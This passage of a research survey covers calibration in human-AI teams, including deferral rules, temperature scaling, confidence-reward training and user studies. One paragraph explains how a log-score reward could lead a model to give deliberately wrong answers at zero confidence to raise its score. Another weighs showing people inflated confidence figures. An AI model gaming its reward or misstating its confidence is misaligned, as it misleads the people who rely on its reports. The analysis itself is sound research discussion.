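This formula also multiplies probabilities and assumes that the evidence is independent. Suppose a model gives 80% to "cat" for a picture that shows either a cat or a dog. The person also answers "cat", as they do for 80% of cats and 20% of dogs. The formula gives 94%. But if the model has already used everything the person can see, the person's answer adds no information and the correct figure is still 80%.

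So a perfect model can make this kind of team miscalibrated. If the model already gives the true probability for every picture, any informative human answer moves the team's result away from that probability. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore predicted that better model calibration would not give the best team when the person and the model see the same thing.

They tested this on ImageNet-16H, a set of images in 16 categories with 28,997 classifications by 145 people. They created versions of one image classifier by making its probabilities more or less extreme, which changed its calibration but not its answers. They combined each version with one human answer per image. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combination, whether they compared the combinations by accuracy, ECE or log score.

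A second test used HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion photographs, with computer programs standing in for the human. When the simulated human saw only the patient's age, sex and the position of the lesion, the best-calibrated image classifier produced the best team on all three measures. When the simulated human was a copy of the classifier, the most accurate team used the worst-calibrated version. This supports the paper's explanation, because calibration helped only when the simulated human shared no information with the classifier.

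Simulating the humans let the researchers control exactly what information was shared, but the results are weaker evidence about real doctors. The tests also cover only a program that combines two finished answers, whereas a person talking to a chatbot can ask for its reasons and may notice that they both relied on the same fact.

### Choosing who should answer

Instead of combining answers, a team can use a rule that assigns each question to either the person or the model. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, to make as few mistakes as possible, the rule must identify which of the two is more likely to answer each question correctly. An accurate estimate of the person's overall accuracy is not enough.

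Suppose a model reads 80% of scans correctly. A doctor reads 95% correctly when she has treated the patient before and 55% when she hasn't, and half of the patients are new to her. She is right on 75% overall, so a rule that uses only the scan sends every case to the model and is right 80% of the time. If the rule could also use the doctor's history with each patient, it would send the patients she knows to her and the rest to the model, and be right 87.5% of the time.

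No amount of data about the scans will recover that difference. If the doctor chose when to take over, she could use what she knows about the patient, but she would also need to judge when the model is likely to do better than she would.

Nalisnick and colleagues say that delegation preserves each member's calibration, because every answer comes from one calibrated member. But a member who is calibrated over all the questions they could have answered is not necessarily calibrated over the ones they receive. In the deferral example, the person split the model's questions into a harder half and an easier half, and the model's 65% confidence was wrong for both. Delegation is certain to preserve calibration only if the rule keeps together all the questions that the model treats alike.

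### What could explain the observed results

In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people must have given the chatbot more weight than themselves or treated its agreement as extra evidence, because equal averaging cannot explain how confident they became. On MMLU, their average confidence was 54% alone and 80% with help. Even if the chatbot had been 100% confident in every answer, an equal average would have been only 77%. On QuALITY, the same calculation gives a maximum of 69%, but people's average confidence with help was 75%.

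Deferral could explain why people using the chatbot became slightly overconfident on MMLU but not on QuALITY, if the chatbot did worse on the MMLU questions that people couldn't answer. But they may simply have overrated the chatbot in general, as participants in Fernandes and colleagues' LSAT study overrated ChatGPT. Double counting is the most likely cause of the badly overconfident votes, but it can't explain the confidence of a single person who asked one chatbot.

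To tell these explanations apart, researchers need the person's answer and confidence before any help, the model's own answer and confidence, and the person's final answer and confidence, all for the same question. The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Averaging | Accuracy is above the team's confidence when the person and the model agreed from the start |
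| Double counting | People who used the same model choose the same wrong option more often than people who used different models |
| Deferral | The model is less accurate on the questions where people adopted its answer than on the others |
| Overrating the model | People's confidence in the model is above its accuracy over all questions |

Bowman and colleagues' participants answered different questions with and without help, so there is no earlier answer to compare with the final one. The experiments by Recchia and colleagues are better suited to testing for deferral because they recorded people's confidence before and after showing them the model's answer. To test for double counting, researchers would also need to assign people at random to a shared model or to different ones.

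The test for deferral also needs many questions. If a model is right on 55 of 100 deferred answers, the standard error of its accuracy is about 5 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points would be barely distinguishable from chance.

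## Do better confidence signals lead to better joint judgement?

Better confidence signals can make people's confidence in a model's answers more accurate, but they have improved the accuracy of their joint answers less. Someone who learns that a model is unsure still needs another way to find the right answer. People may also never see the model's confidence, or may misread it.

### Dividing the scores by a constant

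A language model calculates a score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling, the repair that Guo and colleagues recommend, divides every score by the same constant $T$ before the conversion:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score of option $k$. Suppose a model gives 90% to option B and 3.3% to each of the other three, so B is 27 times as likely as each of them. Dividing the scores by 2 replaces this ratio with its square root, 5.2, and B's probability falls to 5.2 / (5.2 + 3) = 63%. B is still the most likely option, so the answer and the accuracy stay the same. A constant below 1 raises the top option's probability, which suits an underconfident model. With $T = 0.5$, the 90% becomes 99.6%.

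Researchers choose the constant by finding the value of $T$ that gives the best log score on a set of questions with known answers. Guo and colleagues tried this in 19 tests on image and text classifiers from that time. ECE ended below 3 points in 18 of the 19 tests, and for the 110-layer ResNet it fell from 16.5 points to 1.3. A more flexible method, which fitted about 10,000 numbers instead of one, raised the same ResNet's ECE to 25.5 points because it adapted to chance patterns in the answers used for fitting.

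A single constant can correct a model that is overconfident about everything, but not one that is overconfident in some subjects and underconfident in others. The respondent who gave 80% confidence to every history and law question had no overall calibration error, so the best constant would be 1, which changes nothing. The constant also depends on the questions used to choose it, and one chosen on easy questions will probably leave a model overconfident on hard ones.

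Temperature scaling doesn't help much with finding mistakes either. With two options, it never changes how answers rank by confidence, so AUROC stays the same. With more options, the ranking can change, but the method isn't designed to improve it.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Temperature scaling adjusts option probabilities, which chatbot users rarely see. Another approach is to train the model to write a more accurate percentage for its confidence. Developers often train models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and the rewarded ones become more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so wild guesses are not penalized. This may be one reason post-training harms calibration.

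In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues subtract a penalty based on the Brier score. If $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, then

$$\text{reward} = a - (q - a)^2.$$

A right answer at 100% confidence earns a reward of 1, and a wrong answer at 100% earns −1. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 100%, its average reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. If it states 60%, its average reward is 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, the highest it can get at any stated confidence. A model with a chance $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average if it states $p$ as its confidence. The average reward is therefore highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right and states that answer's actual chance of being right.

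The log score is also a proper scoring rule, but it would be a dangerous choice here because it could reward deliberate mistakes. A model with a 30% chance of being right would score an average of 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 with honest confidence, but it could score 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. By this calculation, deliberate mistakes would score better whenever the chance of being right was below about 65%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier score avoids this because its penalty is bounded. The size of the penalty also matters, because doubling the Brier penalty would again make deliberate mistakes score better whenever the chance of being right was below 50%.

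Damani and colleagues report that their reward substantially improved calibration without reducing accuracy, both on the kinds of questions used in training and on other kinds. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. Their method also outperformed separate classifiers trained to assign a confidence to finished answers. The models worked alone, so these results don't show whether the new percentages would help people make better decisions.

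### What people infer from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a model's confidence people can pick up from its explanations. In the main experiments, 301 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They saw an explanation for each answer but not the probability the model assigned to it. The questions for GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 came from MMLU, and those for GPT-4o came from TriviaQA, a set of short-answer trivia questions.

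Steyvers and colleagues compare people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. They call the difference in calibration the calibration gap and the difference in discrimination the discrimination gap.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model's own confidence | 10.4 points | 15.4 points | 14.1 points |
| ECE, people reading ordinary explanations | 26.4 points | 29.1 points | 16.5 points |
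| ECE, people reading matched wording | 15.0 points | 22.5 points | 11.1 points |
| AUROC, model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUROC, people reading ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUROC, people reading matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

People given ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities distinguished the two fairly well. On the MMLU questions, people also clearly overestimated the models' accuracy.

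The choice of questions may have caused some of that overestimation. The researchers spread the questions evenly over the range of model confidence, which meant including more hard ones than usual. GPT-4o was right on 63% of the selected questions but 85% of a larger sample, so someone who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated it by 22 points. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, whose accuracy was 50% on the selected questions and 51% on the full set.

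People became more confident with each increase in the length of the explanation, but they didn't get better at spotting the model's mistakes. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Across the three models, average AUROC, which measures how well people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest version. The statistical test supported there being no real difference between the two.

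The figures for matched wording come partly from a simulation. In the second experiment, people read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's confidence. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording fitted the model's probability. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" fitted probabilities up to 65% and "sure" fitted those above 75%. They chose these cut-offs because they gave good results on the same data, so the table somewhat overstates the benefit. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the ECE for GPT-3.5 was 20.3 points and the AUROC was 0.65, both still better than with ordinary explanations.

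Matching the wording of a model's explanation to the model's confidence probably does improve people's confidence judgements, but it did not make their answers more accurate. People could recognise doubtful answers but didn't know enough to replace them with better ones. After reading GPT-3.5's or PaLM 2's explanation, they chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

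A phrase that signals confidence or doubt well in one language may not do so in another. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted models to answer MMLU questions with expressions of certainty or doubt in five languages. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 15% of the time on average, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. In Japanese, where speakers often use cautious phrases out of convention, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions were weak, such as "I think". But bilingual participants were more likely to ignore such phrases in Japanese than in English, so the extra caution gave them little protection against wrong answers. A developer who wants to match wording to confidence would have to test the phrases in each language.

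### When the model's confidence rubs off

Showing a percentage avoids vague wording, but it can change how confident people are in their own answers. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people used details such as age, education and occupation to predict whether someone's income was above $50,000. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. In the middle stage, they gave their own prediction and confidence before seeing the AI's. The AI was right on 80% of those questions and its average confidence was 80.4%, so it was almost perfectly calibrated overall. People's own predictions were right 64% of the time.

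During the middle stage, participants' average confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's. Some of the shift remained when they worked alone again, and their accuracy did not change. The shift was similar whether the AI advised them, shared the decision with them or made the decision while they watched. The shift was smaller when participants learned after each question whether they had been right.

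Whether a person's calibration improves depends on whether the AI's confidence is closer to that person's accuracy than their own confidence was. Li and colleagues divided people into four groups by their confidence and accuracy in the middle stage:

| Person's confidence | People | Effect of moving towards the AI's 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Above their accuracy and above 80% | 25 | Improves calibration |
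| Above their accuracy but below 80% | 201 | Worsens calibration |
| Below their accuracy but above 80% | 0 | Worsens calibration |
| Below their accuracy and below 80% | 44 | Improves calibration, until confidence rises too far past accuracy |

Three-quarters of the participants were in the second group. Someone who is right 64% of the time and reports 72% confidence is overconfident by 8 points. If their confidence rises to 78% because they keep seeing the AI report figures around 80%, they become overconfident by 14 points. The AI's figures matched its own accuracy but were a poor guide to the person's.

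Everyone in the experiment saw the AI's confidence, so no comparison group shows how much confidence would have risen with practice alone. Practice is unlikely to fully explain the change, because some people who started above the AI's level became less confident. Li and colleagues also report that, in the second group, people whose confidence was closer to the AI's had higher calibration errors. This adds little evidence, because among people with the same accuracy, this pattern follows from how the group is defined.

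The shift matters most for teams that adopt whichever answer has higher confidence. If a person who is right 64% of the time reports about 80% confidence, comparing confidence no longer shows that the AI is usually the better choice. In the group using this rule, people with higher calibration errors tended to have less accurate teams (correlation −0.43). But overconfident people often have high calibration errors because their accuracy is low, and low accuracy would hurt the team anyway.

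### When exaggeration helps

A calibrated confidence score doesn't always lead to the best decision. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou reported that exaggerating a model's confidence can improve people's performance. This fits the ImageNet-16H results in the previous section.

Exaggerating a model's confidence can help if people give its advice too little weight. Suppose a person and a model disagree on a two-option question. The person is 75% confident, the model is 80% confident, both are calibrated, and their errors are independent. The model is right in 57% of such disagreements, so the person should switch. If people switch only when the model shows at least 90% confidence, showing the calibrated 80% leaves them with their own answer, which is right 43% of the time. Showing 95% instead would raise their accuracy in these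 disagreements to 57%.

But the person would then see 95% beside an answer that has a 57% chance of being right. The same exaggeration would also mislead someone who was justifiably 90% confident. The model is right in only 31% of its disagreements with such a person, but they might accept its answer after seeing the 95%. Exaggeration therefore works only if the designer knows how much people discount the advice, and it could stop working once people learn that the figures are inflated.

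*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show the opposite, that calibrated confidence greatly improves decisions. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated AI, which was right on half of them and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 points after advice with "calibrated" labels and by 2 points after advice with "miscalibrated" labels.

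However, a label in this experiment counted as calibrated if it showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. By that definition, if 80% confidence earned a "high" label, every wrong answer a calibrated model gave at 80% would count as miscalibrated. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of discrimination than for the value of calibration. Every participant also saw the same labels on the same puzzles, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the result.

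### Calibration relative to the person's own confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez gave another reason in 2023 why a calibrated model may not be enough. When a person has information the model lacks, the model's confidence should be calibrated relative to the person's own confidence, an idea called human-aligned calibration.

Suppose a model chooses between two diagnoses for 200 patients. It reports 80% confidence for 100 of them and 60% for the other 100, and it is perfectly calibrated. A doctor who has examined the patients either agrees with the model's diagnosis or doubts it:

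| Model's confidence | Doctor's view | Patients | Model right | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Agrees | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| 80% | Doubts | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 60% | Agrees | 50 | 32 | 64% |
| 60% | Doubts | 50 | 28 | 56% |

The model reports 80% when the medical record looks clear. If the doctor still has doubts, she has usually noticed something that isn't in the record. When the model reports 60%, the case is hard for both of them, so her doubts are weaker evidence that the model is wrong.

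The best policy is to reject the model's diagnosis only when the model is 80% confident and the doctor has doubts. This gives 72 + 12 + 32 + 28 = 144 correct diagnoses. But it requires her to act on her doubts when the model's confidence is high and ignore them when it is low, which few people would think of doing. She gets 134 right if she rejects only the diagnoses she doubts at 60%, and 138 if she rejects every diagnosis she doubts. No rule that trusts the model at least as much at 80% as at 60% can beat 140, the score for always accepting its answer.

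The solution is to ask for the doctor's view first and then display the model's accuracy for cases like this one. The program would show 90%, 40%, 64% or 56%, and the doctor could accept any diagnosis above 50%. This is a form of multicalibration, with groups defined by the doctor's confidence.

It requires a record of the person's earlier judgements, and small groups make the estimates noisy. In the example, the crucial 40% comes from only 20 patients, so its standard error is about 11 percentage points. The experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that the record will also slowly go out of date if seeing the model's confidence changes how confident people are in their own answers.

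### Training people

People can also learn to give better confidence ratings. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback after every session. Calibration improved considerably, and nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The benefits carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others. One session may therefore be enough to improve calibration on a particular task, but people trained on quiz questions will not necessarily become better at judging a chatbot's answers.

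More recent work tries to change people's confidence directly. Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 121 people to predict whether share prices would rise or fall, based on short summaries of company announcements. Participants then saw an AI's prediction and could change their own. When the two disagreed, these are the shares of cases in which people switched to the AI's prediction:

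| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More confident in their own prediction | 27.9% | 20.9% |
| Less confident in their own prediction | 41.2% | 43.2% |

The paper claims that shaping people's confidence could improve team performance by nearly 50%. This figure was calculated from the table, not measured in an intervention, and reflects a rise from 27.9% to 41.2% in how often people accepted correct advice, a relative increase of about 48%. Achieving it would require controlling people's confidence perfectly and lowering it only when the AI was right. If lower confidence had the same effect in every case, people would switch to right predictions 13 percentage points more often and to wrong ones 22 points more often.

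Takayanagi and colleagues wrote positive, neutral and negative versions of each summary with the same facts, and found that participants were more confident after reading a positive or negative version than a neutral one. Since the facts were the same, there is little reason to expect that participants were also more accurate.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested an intervention on real decisions, although the AI in their main experiments was simulated. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, and both groups could see the AI's confidence. In the medical task, that confidence was calibrated by design, but doctors still accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with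 40% otherwise.

The researchers then had the AI explain why its answer might be wrong when people's trust was high, and why it might be right when their trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Each condition had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople. The method also required people to rate their trust after every question, because the researchers could not estimate it accurately from behaviour alone.
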